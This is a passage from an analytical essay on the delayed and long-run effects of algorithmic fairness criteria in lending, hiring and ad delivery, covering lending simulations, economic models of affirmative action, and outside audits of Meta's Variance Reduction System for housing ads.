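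The results also depend on the figure of 18% for group A's share. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the same records and reports that black people make up 12% of the two groups. A smaller share would make the result for parity more secure, because the bank would have less reason to hold back in group A. The result for equal opportunity would be less secure, because that criterion also leads to over-lending when group A is small enough. In the worked example, this over-lending begins as the share falls from 18% to 12%, but that does not show that it would in the real data.

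Other features of the data limit how well the simulation's results apply to real lending. The sample represents people with credit records, who may differ from loan applicants. Being late on an existing debt also differs from failing to repay a new loan, which may be larger or have worse terms.

A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia separately supports one step in the argument, that closing a gap with thresholds brings in more people who default. Meursault and co-authors studied credit scores in richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Setting a separate threshold for low- and moderate-income areas reduced the disparity between the two, but it also classified more people who would default as good risks. A more sophisticated scoring model improved the trade-off. The researchers did not measure what later happened to the people misclassified as good risks.

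### Score changes that nobody observed

The weakest part of the simulation is the effect of a loan on the borrower. Liu and colleagues chose the figures of +75 and −150 and did not estimate them from the records. The bank's decisions do not depend on these figures, so it is easy to see how much they matter in the worked example, with group A at 18% of applicants:

| Points for repayment / default | Average change in A, unconstrained | Average change in A, parity |
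|---|---|---|
| +37.5 / −150 | +2.8 | −19.7 |
| +75 / −150 | +7.9 | −5.6 |
| +75 / −100 | +8.6 | +5.6 |
| +150 / −150 | +18.0 | +22.5 |

If a default takes away 100 points instead of 150, parity no longer does active harm, although group A would still do better under the unconstrained policy. If repayment adds as many points as a default takes away, parity is the better policy for group A. All four rows satisfy the assumption that the bank is at least as cautious as its borrowers need it to be, so the theorems can't be used to choose between them. The theorems show that parity can do harm, but finding out whether it did so at a particular bank would require measuring the relevant numbers there.

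Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, describe knowing these numbers as a very strong assumption. The chance of repaying is the hardest to estimate, because a bank that has always maximised profit has made few loans to people with low scores, the same people a fairness constraint would have it lend to.

They tested how serious this problem is by simulating a bank that had used the unconstrained policy and wanted to predict the results of other thresholds. An ordinary regression on the bank's past loans made large errors when the new threshold was low. They reduced the errors with a method that also models how likely each person was to get a loan in the past. This method requires past decisions to have been at least slightly random, so that the records include a few borrowers whom the bank would normally have refused.

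Creager and colleagues also considered a bank that estimates the chances of repayment slightly wrong because it uses one repayment curve for both races instead of two. Over several rounds of lending under equal opportunity, this error changed the bank's profits little but made its predictions of how each group's scores would change less reliable. A model could therefore seem good enough for the bank's purposes but still predict the effect on group A poorly. A bank that tried to maximise group A's average score directly, as Liu and colleagues propose, would face the same difficulty.

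Their model also takes the quality of the bank's scores as fixed, but a bank that has to meet a fairness criterion may decide to spend more or less on predicting who will repay. Hardt and colleagues thought that equalized odds would give institutions a reason to collect better data. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), Fu and colleagues found that a parity requirement can instead lead firms to invest less in accuracy, which can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group. Parity could therefore harm group A even if defaults did little damage to credit scores.

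### What a refusal costs

In the model, a person the bank turns away is no worse off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refused application can lower a credit score, but consider this effect small compared with that of a default. Creager and colleagues object that going without a loan may cause other financial problems.

This assumption favours policies that lend less. In the worked example, the unconstrained bank refuses 85 people in group A, and parity with group A at 18% reduces this to 40. If each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 30 points, the group's average score is the same under both policies. If the drop is larger, parity is better. With a drop of 50 points, the average falls by 34.6 points under the unconstrained policy, 25.6 under parity and 23.1 under equal opportunity, so parity does relative good while still lowering the average.

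Liu and colleagues point out that their model can include a drop in score for people who are refused a loan. They add that their results still hold if the benefit of getting a loan rather than being refused rises with the score, and if the unconstrained policy does not lower group A's average. In the example, the second condition fails once a refusal lowers the score by more than about nine points. They are probably right that a refusal lowers a real credit score by less than that, or at least by far less than a default does. But if the score stands for someone's finances more generally, being unable to borrow for a car or a training course could easily do more harm than a nine-point drop.

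Valdrighi and colleagues ran simulations in which a refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points. Their bank makes one round of decisions, scores change, and the bank applies the same thresholds again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change the population they describe, notes that Liu and colleagues' model is easy to restate in these terms. Valdrighi and colleagues use this approach to ask whether a bank would regret caring too little about fairness.

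Whether enforcement harms the group depends on how the bank defines fairness. Under one definition, it tries to reduce the refusal rate of whichever group has the higher one. When repayment added 75 points and a default subtracted 150, the bank did best by giving fairness a weight of at least about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lowered the threshold for black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged. For any smaller weight, there was a fairer policy that left neither the bank nor the group with more refusals worse off in the second round, and left at least one of them better off. When repayment added 150 points, the minimum weight rose to 0.27.

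In the other version, which used a penalty form of demographic parity, the bank tried to reduce the gap between the groups' refusal rates. It also raised the threshold for white applicants, to 700 at one point, and lost good borrowers. Its second-round results were best when it ignored fairness.

These findings are more consistent with the outcome curve than they may seem. An unconstrained bank lends to too few people in group A, so some extra lending can help both sides, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that a slightly lower threshold need not reduce anyone's expected score. Lowering it much further risks harm. The researchers also judge fairness by refusals, however, so a policy could do well in their comparison even if borrowers' average score fell.

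### Whether the average score measures welfare

Liu and colleagues say that many of their results would also hold if Δμ_A stood for well-being more broadly. But the simulation tracks only credit scores, and a loan affects a person's life in other ways. Someone who borrows to repair a car may keep her job even if she later defaults. Someone else may lose her home after a default, which is much worse than losing 150 points. The model overstates the harm of over-lending if the first kind of case is more common and understates it if the second is, but the results don't show which is more common.

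The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Under parity in the worked example, well over half of the borrowers in group A repay and end up with higher scores. The average falls only because a default lowers a score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. Whether this is a bad result for group A depends on how one weighs smaller gains for more people against larger losses for fewer. Liu and colleagues mention effects on individuals and on the spread of scores as subjects for later work.

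A credit score also depends partly on a credit bureau's choices. Creager and colleagues simulated a bureau that tries to help by raising every score below 600 to 600. More people in the protected group then qualified for loans, but their ability to repay had not changed. When the bank's threshold for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse. Demographic parity was more sensitive to the change than equal opportunity, because it led the bank to lend to more of the people whose scores the bureau had raised.

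Valdrighi and colleagues found a case where the bank would not have seen the harm in its own figures. They assumed that a default lowers an applicant's score by 150 points, that repayment and refusal leave it unchanged, and that the bank judges itself by the accuracy of its decisions. As the bank gave more weight to fairness, it lent to more black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. Yet in the second round, the refusal rate it used to measure fairness was no worse, and its decisions became more accurate. Accuracy rose because the people who had defaulted now had such low scores that the bank could refuse them and usually be right.

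## Whether the harm persists when decisions repeat and people respond

Liu and colleagues model a single round of lending, in which a borrower who defaults loses 150 points. A real bank keeps lending, and people adjust to what they expect from it. They may learn a skill or improve their finances because a job or a loan now seems within reach, or they may stop applying. These responses can undo the harm of a single round or add to it. Economists studying hiring worked out several of these possibilities decades before anyone applied fairness criteria to machine learning.

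### Expectations that come true

*An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action* (Foster and Vohra, 1992) models employers who choose whom to hire and workers who choose whether to invest in training. The workers belong to two classes that differ only in their labels. The model has an equilibrium in which employers discriminate and another in which they don't. In either equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The discriminatory one is Pareto inferior, meaning that moving to the other would help some people and hurt nobody. Foster and Vohra base their case for affirmative action on this comparison.

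Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show in detail how a market can get stuck. Their employers want to promote only qualified workers, but they see only a worker's group and an imperfect test result. Workers become qualified by training, which costs some people more than others. A worker trains if the cost is below

ω × (chance of promotion if qualified − chance of promotion if unqualified)

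where ω is the value of the better job to the worker. The spread of training costs is the same in both groups.

One of their examples uses a test with three possible results. Only qualified workers pass and only unqualified workers fail, but 30% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified get an unclear result. Suppose the better job is worth 0.7 to a worker and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 2 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 3 by promoting an unqualified one. The employer will therefore promote workers with unclear results only if at least half of all workers in their group are qualified.

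If employers promote group B's unclear cases, a qualified worker is certain of promotion and an unqualified one has a 20% chance. Training is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% of group B train. If employers reject group A's unclear cases, a qualified worker has a 70% chance and an unqualified one has none. Training is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so only 49% of group A train. These rates justify the employers' treatment of each group, yet the groups differ only because employers expected them to. No single employer can change this by promoting group A's unclear cases, because workers don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

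### How a quota can lower skills

Now suppose the government requires demographic parity, so employers must promote both groups at the same rate. They have been promoting 65% of group B and 34% of group A. If group A is 5% of the workforce, employers lose less by promoting more of group A than by promoting fewer of group B, much as Liu and colleagues' bank raised its lending to a small protected group.

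Promoting group A's unclear cases brings its rate up to 59%. To reach 65%, employers must also promote about 14% of the workers who failed the test. Someone who skips training now has a better chance of promotion, so training is worth only 0.48 and slightly fewer people train. Employers then have to promote more of those who fail, which further weakens the incentive to train. The process settles when 44% of group A are qualified and employers promote 21% of those who fail.

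| Per 100 workers | Group A, no quota | Group A, quota | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 49 | 44 | 56 |
| Promoted | 34 | 65 | 65 |
| Promoted but unqualified | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| Average payoff per worker (value of promotions less cost of training) | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers now believe group A is less skilled than they did before the quota, and their new belief is accurate.

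While the quota lasts, group A's workers are better off than before (last row of the table), because they get many more of the better jobs and spend less on training. But the quota damages their skills and reputation. If the government withdrew it, employers would go back to rejecting group A's unclear cases, and promotions would fall back to 34. A regulator who wanted a permanent quota could accept this outcome, but one who hoped that a few years of equal promotion would change employers' minds would be disappointed.

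### When the same quota works

Coate and Loury also show that a quota can eliminate the stereotype. Under equal promotion rates, a skills gap can survive only if an easier standard discourages so much training that it leads to no more promotions than the harder one. This cannot happen if training responds only weakly to the standard. In the example, the threshold is one half. If employers promoted unclear cases and fewer than half of group B trained, the same rounds of adjustment would raise group A's share of qualified workers until it matched group B's, and employers would no longer need the quota. As a rough rule, a quota works if employers can learn little from the test about who has trained, or if the average worker thinks training is a poor investment even when the incentive is strongest.

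Eliminating a stereotype is not always an improvement. Employers might lower their opinion of group B instead of raising their opinion of group A, which could leave both groups worse off.

Whether a preference widens or narrows the skills gap also depends on how high employers' standards are to begin with. Suppose training is harder for group A because its schools are worse, and employers' beliefs about the group reflect only this real difference. If the standards are already fairly easy to meet, even a modest preference for group A reduces its incentive to train and widens the gap. If they are so high that training rarely helps anyone meet them, the same preference encourages group A to train and narrows the gap.

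Paying group A's workers a bonus for winning promotion is generally safer than a quota, because it makes training more valuable whatever standard employers set. Paying employers to promote them can backfire in the same way as the quota, because employers respond by lowering the standard. But if employers promote nobody from group A, workers don't expect to win the bonus, so it has no effect. Coate and Loury think a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

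Later models changed other assumptions. In *Affirmative Action in a Competitive Economy* (Moro and Norman, 1999), firms compete for workers in a frictionless labour market, and a quota can still leave the groups in different positions. In *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017), workers also have to guess whether a firm has made the investments they would need to do well there. Affirmative action is much less effective when both sides doubt each other.

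### Parity only at the point of entry

The simplest remedy in Coate and Loury's model would be to require employers to treat workers with equal test scores equally, which would give both groups the same reason to train. Coate and Loury set this option aside because a regulator can see who was promoted but not everything the employer knew. An auditor with access to a hiring algorithm and its inputs might be able to enforce the rule.

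*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) gives a reason why that might still not be enough. In its model, the groups are equally able on average, but members of a group with a poor reputation, here group A, pay more to acquire skills. The paper justifies this assumption with research on how a group's social standing affects its members' access to resources, for example through segregated neighbourhoods. An employer who ignores group membership and looks only at education will hire fewer people from group A, because fewer of them could afford the education. The group's reputation then stays low, and the next generation faces the same costs.

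Their proposal divides the labour market into a temporary stage and a permanent one. Firms must give both groups equal rates of entry to the temporary stage, but can hire whomever they like for permanent jobs. The process then runs as follows:

1. More workers from group A enter the temporary stage.
2. Some of them do well and build up a personal record of good results.
3. Their records raise the group's reputation, which is the share of its members who have recently produced good results.
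4. A better reputation lowers the cost of education for the next generation, so more of them invest in it.
5. As the groups' qualifications become more alike, firms choose equal shares of both for permanent jobs, and eventually they would do so at entry without the rule.

Hu and Chen prove that the groups end up equal. Under certain market conditions, the new equilibrium is also better for everyone than the one that results from ignoring group membership or using it to guess at skill. In an earlier version, *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market* (2017), they made the second claim without mentioning conditions. Liu and colleagues describe the proposal as reminiscent of Foster and Vohra's argument.

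Parity helps here because one worker's success lowers costs for others in the group, whereas Coate and Loury keep each group's training costs fixed. The policy's design also preserves the reward for effort, because workers helped into the temporary stage must still earn a good record to get a permanent skilled job. In Coate and Loury's model, the quota applies to the better job itself, so workers who get it have nothing further to work for.

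In lending, this difference means that a parity rule for small first loans, followed by ordinary credit checks for larger ones, would resemble Hu and Chen's proposal more than a parity rule for all loans would. Its effect would still depend on whether one borrower's success makes it easier for others in her group to repay. That is plausible where families and neighbours share money or advice, but a bank's scoring formula does not guarantee it.

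### People who stop applying

A fairness criterion usually covers the people who apply, and that population can change. Zhang and co-authors (2019) studied whether groups keep using a system that makes decisions about them, which is called group retention. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites their work for the point that a criterion applied to decisions does not account for harm to people who have yet to apply.

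Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator in which this can happen. It starts with 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose characteristics come from the Adult census data. Each person has a fixed chance of defaulting. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, because they have invested the money. Each group's rate of applications depends on its average wealth and its recent approvals:

application rate = base rate (higher for wealthier groups) + 0.3 × Σ e^(−2 × time since each past approval)

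Every approval therefore encourages more applications from that group for a while, and a group that the bank often refuses gradually applies less. The men start out richer. A learning algorithm sets the bank's policy and tries to anticipate how applicants will respond. These are averages over ten runs:

| What the bank maximises | Final wealth gap | Men's growth in wealth relative to women's | Profit (millions) |
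|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 1,181 | 4.7 times | 7.5 |
| Profit, less a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 1,087 | 4.0 times | 7.4 |
| Profit, less a penalty for unequal average wealth | 47 | 1.05 times | 4.9 |

The bank in the second row met equal opportunity early on, after which the penalty stopped affecting its decisions and it behaved almost like the bank in the first row. It approved equal shares of good applicants from both groups, but men went on to file four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given period peaked early and fell to 1.8%, while the share of men kept rising.

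Palit and colleagues describe this as reproducing the delayed impact that Liu and colleagues found, but it is a weaker result. The equal opportunity bank left a slightly smaller gap than the profit-maximising bank, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The criterion failed to help women, but there is no sign that it hurt them. No policy could have lowered their average wealth, because a default in this simulator costs the borrower nothing, whereas harm to borrowers who defaulted drove Liu and colleagues' result.

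The simulation results also depend on how well the bank learns. With a simpler learning algorithm that did not anticipate applicants' responses, the bank ended up approving almost everyone under most objectives. The wealth gap then grew to more than 3,000, the largest of all, because the richer group applied more often. Under these assumptions, treating applicants equally enlarges an existing difference in who applies.

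D'Amour and co-authors (2020) had earlier simulated lending to two groups with a fixed pool of applicants. Palit and colleagues report that, in this simulation, a bank that enforced equal opportunity did long-term harm to the disadvantaged group, while a profit-maximising bank did not. They also report that analysing a single round did not predict how the system would behave later. Nobody could stop applying in that model, so the harm must have come from what happened to people within the pool. In Palit and colleagues' own simulator, where approvals and wealth affect who applies, women fare about as badly under the profit-maximising bank as under the equal opportunity bank.

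### Loans that lose money at first

Repetition can also reduce what a fairness rule costs the bank. A bank that earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default expects to lose 0.5 on a first loan to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying. Suppose that repaying raises her chance of repaying each later loan to 90%, and that the bank stops lending to her if she ever defaults. At the outset, the second loan is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to the bank, and the third is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32. The bank expects to lose 0.15 over two rounds but gain 0.17 over three, so a bank that planned at least three rounds ahead would make the first loan even without a fairness rule.

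This does not make the loans that caused the harm in the one-round example profitable. There, parity led the bank to lend to people with a 40% chance of repaying. Even if a single repayment raised such a borrower's chance to 90%, and the bank could keep lending forever, the later profits would total 2.0, only enough to cancel the expected loss on the first loan.

Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of this argument for two rounds. Lending to someone exactly at the bank's break-even point costs it nothing on average in the first round. If she repays, her score rises and her next loan is profitable, and if she defaults, the bank can turn her away. So if repayment raises scores at all, a slightly lower threshold is profitable by the second round, provided the bank loses money only on loans it makes. In their simulation, even when repayment added only 37.5 points and a default took away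 150, the bank did best with a threshold of about 620 for black applicants, instead of 655. The proof assumes that the bank helps the worse-off group without raising the threshold for the other group. If it also lends less to the advantaged group, as demographic parity can require, the gain from lending to the worse-off group must exceed the profit lost on the advantaged group.

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, extend the question to many rounds. Their fairness rule limits the gap between the groups' average scores after the loans, and they measure its cost as

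price of fairness = 1 − (best profit under the rule ÷ best profit without it)

for the worst possible case. In one round this can come close to 1, meaning that the rule destroys nearly all the profit, even when the groups have almost identical scores to begin with. Over many rounds, a bank can keep the cost low by lending to everyone whose score it expects to rise or stay the same, including people on whom it loses money at first. Scores drift upwards until they reach the top of the scale, where borrowers are very reliable. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy reduced the gap between groups and earned more in total than a bank that maximised profit in each round.

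The theorems need strong assumptions, because a score that should rise on average can still fall. In one version, everyone who gets a loan must be very unlikely to default. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the advantaged group leads by 10 points among eligible borrowers, the chance of default must be well below 10% and shrink by at least two-thirds each time a borrower repays. The applicant with a 70% chance of repaying would not meet this condition. In the other version, the bank makes many loans to each person before it updates the score, so that luck averages out.

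Jabbari and Wang also assume that the bank never lends to someone whose expected score would fall and on whom it would lose money. Demographic parity did harm in one round through exactly those loans, so their result doesn't conflict with that of Liu and colleagues, and it doesn't justify demographic parity. The result also doesn't cover people with the lowest scores. They never get a loan, so any part of the gap between groups that is due to them remains.

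Parity and equal opportunity do worse in the work Jabbari and Wang build on. They report that when a bank repeatedly applies either criterion without considering future effects, the groups can stagnate or drift further apart. They credit this finding to Liu and colleagues, whose model has only one round, and to Zhang and co-authors (2020), who studied how qualifications change over the long term while people's scores stay fixed. According to Jabbari and Wang, a policy that ignores fairness at least avoids stagnation, although it cannot always close the gap.

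### When criteria stop conflicting

The conflict between criteria in Chouldechova's identity depends on a difference in base rates. A bank can't change the base rates within one set of decisions, but over time its decisions can change how many people in each group are able to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues report that Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) showed such effects can make common fairness criteria compatible.

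Coate and Loury's example shows how this could work. In the good equilibrium, employers promote the unclear cases in both groups, and 56% of each group train. Employers promote 65% of each group, including every qualified worker and 20% of the unqualified, so 86% of the people promoted are qualified. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive value all hold at once, even though the test is imperfect. Hu and Chen likewise argue that their final equilibrium satisfies the leading definitions of fairness for groups and individuals.

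In the patronising equilibrium, selection rates are also equal, but employers promote 37% of group A's unqualified workers and 20% of group B's. Only 68% of the people they promote from group A are qualified. A regulator who monitored only selection rates could not distinguish the two outcomes. One who also tracked performance after promotion could see which outcome the market was heading towards, and in this example the difference in performance would be large.

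### Evidence from outside the models

The models give different results mainly because they are built on different assumptions about behaviour. In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, a survey of this research, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe that studies typically propose a model of how a population changes, show that some policy becomes unfair in it, and then suggest a fairer one. The researcher's choice of model therefore has a lot of influence over which policy looks best. Modelling more rounds can make this worse, because other influences on people's lives may outweigh the lending policy. Gohar and colleagues give that as a practical reason for studying only one step.

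She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, respond to the uncertainty by varying the assumptions. A developer lists the choices that the institution controls, such as the loan threshold, and the facts it cannot control, such as how far a refusal lowers a credit score. The software simulates many combinations and ranks the factors by their effect on long-term fairness. Because chance affects each run, it repeats a simulation until

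1.96 × standard deviation ÷ (mean × √number of runs) < 0.05

If the standard deviation of the unfairness measure were half its mean, this would take 385 runs. A bank can use the ranking to decide which facts are worth measuring before it adopts a criterion. But the ranking covers only the responses that the developer included, so the simulation won't show people giving up on applying unless the developer allows for it.

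Laboratory experiments replace assumed behaviour with the choices of real people. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018), participants played firms and workers in a simple labour market set up to produce discrimination. The researchers then paid firms a subsidy for hiring from the disadvantaged group, and varied its size and duration. Every version practically eliminated discrimination while it lasted. Once the subsidy ended, discrimination returned to its initial level, although the effects of longer subsidies lasted somewhat longer. This counts against the idea that a temporary policy can permanently move a market out of a bad equilibrium. But the experiment tested a subsidy, so it doesn't settle which of Coate and Loury's outcomes a quota would produce. Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), who tested that model in the laboratory in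 *Experimenting with affirmative action*, regard the two outcomes as equally plausible in theory.

No published study of real lending or hiring has observed the predicted long-run harm, in which an algorithmic fairness constraint leaves a protected group worse off over several rounds of decisions. Nor is there field evidence that such constraints are safe in the long run. Palit and colleagues explain why evidence of either kind is hard to get. Standard credit datasets are snapshots taken under one lending policy, so they can't show how people would respond to another. A live experiment could, but a bank would have to use rules it expected to harm some customers, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

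Older affirmative action programmes offer a longer record, but when Coate and Loury wrote, economists had mostly studied how much affirmative action had contributed to the rise in black workers' earnings relative to white workers' since the 1960s. Coate and Loury thought economists had ignored whether the gains would outlast the policy. Programmes also differ in how far they require particular results and how far they regulate procedures, and it was often unclear what firms had to do to comply. A bank that enforces parity through thresholds follows a much more precise rule, so a programme's success or failure would be weak evidence about the effects of that rule. The most informative data would come from a lender that changed its thresholds for one group and then recorded, for several years, who applied, who repaid and what happened to the people it refused.

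## What happened when fairness metrics became binding targets

Some of the evidence missing for lending is available for advertising. From 2023, a court-approved settlement required Meta to meet numerical fairness targets for its housing ads. Outside researchers then bought ads on Meta's platforms to test the system the company had built to meet those targets.

An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Meta's software decides which of those people see it. Meta (2023) acknowledged that users' interests and activity can affect how ads reach different groups, even when advertisers cannot target by gender, age or zip code. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054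 and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which was supposed to make the audience that sees a housing ad more like the eligible audience.

### The variance formula and the coverage targets

The settlement counts impressions. An impression is one display of an ad, so showing an ad to the same person five times makes five impressions. The "variance" of an ad is the share of its impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience:

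variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's delivered share|

Here is an invented example:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 10% | 16% | 62% | 12% |
| Difference | 10 | 4 | 12 | 2 |

The differences add up to 28 points, and the variance is half of that, 14%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 14 in every 100 impressions from white and other users to Black and Hispanic users.

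The settlement calculates eligible shares by weighting each eligible person by the number of ads of any kind they saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. If an audience has 100 men and 100 women, but the men saw twice as many ads, the men's eligible share is two-thirds. This weighting is practical because people who use the platform more give Meta more chances to show them an ad. It also means a group that spends less time on Facebook is entitled to fewer housing ads.

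In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write that the criterion roughly matches equal opportunity if everyone the advertiser targets counts as qualified to see the ad. They consider it closer to demographic parity if the targeting is only a rough guide to who is qualified. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles, estimates their race from surnames and zip codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

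The settlement requires only a certain percentage of housing ads, called the coverage, to stay within the variance limits. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) set out coverage targets that rose in three steps during 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked compliance as the independent reviewer. The table gives the first and last targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with results from Guidehouse's first report and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

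| Ads that must be within the limit | First target | First result | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods.

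### How the system changes who sees an ad

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an ad, the eligible ads compete in an auction. VRS affects the result by multiplying one part of a housing ad's bid:

total bid = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality bid

The quality bid reflects what the ad does for the user's experience. Suppose an ad has an advertiser's bid of 2 and a quality bid of 1. Its total of 3 loses to a rival's 3.5, but multiplying the advertiser's bid by 1.5 raises the total to 4, and the ad wins.

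The software decides when to raise the bid using a numerical summary of the user's activity and whether each group is currently getting too few or too many of the ad's impressions. It does not receive the user's race or sex. Timmaraju and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each impression that went to an under-served group and penalising it for each one that went to an over-served group. One controller handles gender and another handles race, and the bid rises only if both select an increase.

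They tried two versions, one that could only raise bids and one that also lowered the bid whenever it did not raise it, usually by enough to put the ad at the bottom of the auction. In a two-week test on Meta's platforms, the first version reduced the share of ads with a variance above 10% by 54% for gender and 30% for race. The second reduced it by 76% and 54%. The version that also withheld ads from people did better on the metric. The reward does not depend on how many different people see an ad or what the advertiser pays to reach them.

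### Three gaps in the settlement

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They first looked at what the settlement would allow and found three ways to meet its targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

The most obvious problem is that the variance is calculated from impressions rather than people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, Meta could show an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

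Coverage also counts every ad equally, however many people see it. Only 81% of ads must have a racial variance within 10%, so the other 19%, which could be the largest, can exceed it. To see how much this matters, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19% of ads accounted for 78.9% of impressions. At the 5% limit, which 39% of ads may exceed, the largest 39% accounted for 90.3%.

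The third gap is that the settlement has no rule against levelling down, which here means reducing one group's impressions to match the other's. Suppose women and men each make up half of the eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men. Meta could reduce the variance from 10% to zero by cutting the women's impressions to 400, without showing the ad to men any more often.

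Exempting the largest ads would be deliberate gaming, because someone would have to choose which ads to leave out. There is no evidence that Meta did this, and according to the Justice Department, VRS was to operate on all housing ads. The reviewer receives impression counts for each ad, so it could check whether the ads that miss the limit are unusually large, as Imana and colleagues recommend. The other two gaps don't require bad intent. An engineer trying to reduce the variance may show ads repeatedly to the same people or withhold them from others, because both improve the metric.

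### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

To test what VRS did in practice, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once with VRS and once without. Meta may reject unlabelled housing ads, so the researchers used six non-housing ads and turned VRS on by labelling them as housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two education programmes, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran on three audiences to measure racial variance and three to measure gender variance, for a total of 36 pairs.

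The researchers built each audience from North Carolina's voter records, choosing 30,000 people split equally by race and sex. Each ad had a budget of $20, ran for 24 hours and received about 1,500 impressions. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so for the racial tests they took Black voters from some media markets and white voters from others, and inferred viewers' race from their location.

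VRS met the settlement's requirements. It reduced the racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The gender variance needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without VRS.

But VRS reduced the mean number of people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02% on average.

Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the hair-product ad, which Meta's software tended to show to Black users and women. In four of the ad's six pairs, both groups lost reach. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach without a matching gain for the other.

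This doesn't mean VRS generally harms the groups it is supposed to protect. Suppose an ad would reach 300 Black and 700 white users without VRS. If VRS cut the total to 900 but raised the Black share to 42%, the ad would reach 378 Black users, 78 more than before, and 178 fewer white users. The hair-product ad is different because Black users were over-represented in its audience relative to their eligible share, and the formula penalises over-representation as much as under-representation. The results therefore show a loss of access overall and levelling down for one ad, but not what happened to Black users' access to housing ads.

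Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues gave the hair-product ad one of these labels, 55–60% of its impressions went to Black users, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% without VRS. The variance stayed above 10%. This is only one ad, but it suggests that the binding targets changed Meta's behaviour and that the voluntary version of VRS was weaker.

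### How much the experiments can show

The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta used, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with VRS. This is partly circular, because it assumes that VRS works, but they could check the estimate against the voter lists they had uploaded. Meta could match more of the white voters than the Black voters to accounts, which left an audience that was about 43% Black, close to the 42% estimated from the ads.

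The two copies of an ad also went to different audiences so that they would not compete with each other. Some of the difference in cost could therefore come from competition with other advertisers, although repeating each test on three random audiences makes this less likely. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of VRS from that of any other way Meta might treat ads labelled as housing differently.

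Duration may matter more, because Timmaraju and colleagues found that the effect of VRS usually took two weeks to stabilise in their test, whereas these ads ran for a day. A longer or larger campaign might lose more or less reach. Since none of the ads was for housing, only Meta has the data to calculate how many people have missed a real housing ad because of VRS.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They divided the $20 into four budgets of $5 and ran separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In nearly all of 36 comparisons with a single VRS campaign, splitting the budget reached more people and so cost less per person. This held for Black, white, female and male users.

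At least part of the loss under VRS was therefore avoidable. The comparison was with VRS rather than ordinary delivery, so it doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without any loss. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so a platform would probably have to adjust the split to meet the variance targets. Imana and colleagues present the method as an example of what is possible, not as a finished solution. Most advertisers could not use it themselves, because they don't know the race of their audience and the settlement bars Meta from offering targeting options that describe protected groups. Meta could apply it for them, using the estimates of race it already makes for VRS.

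### Meta's account and the end of the settlement

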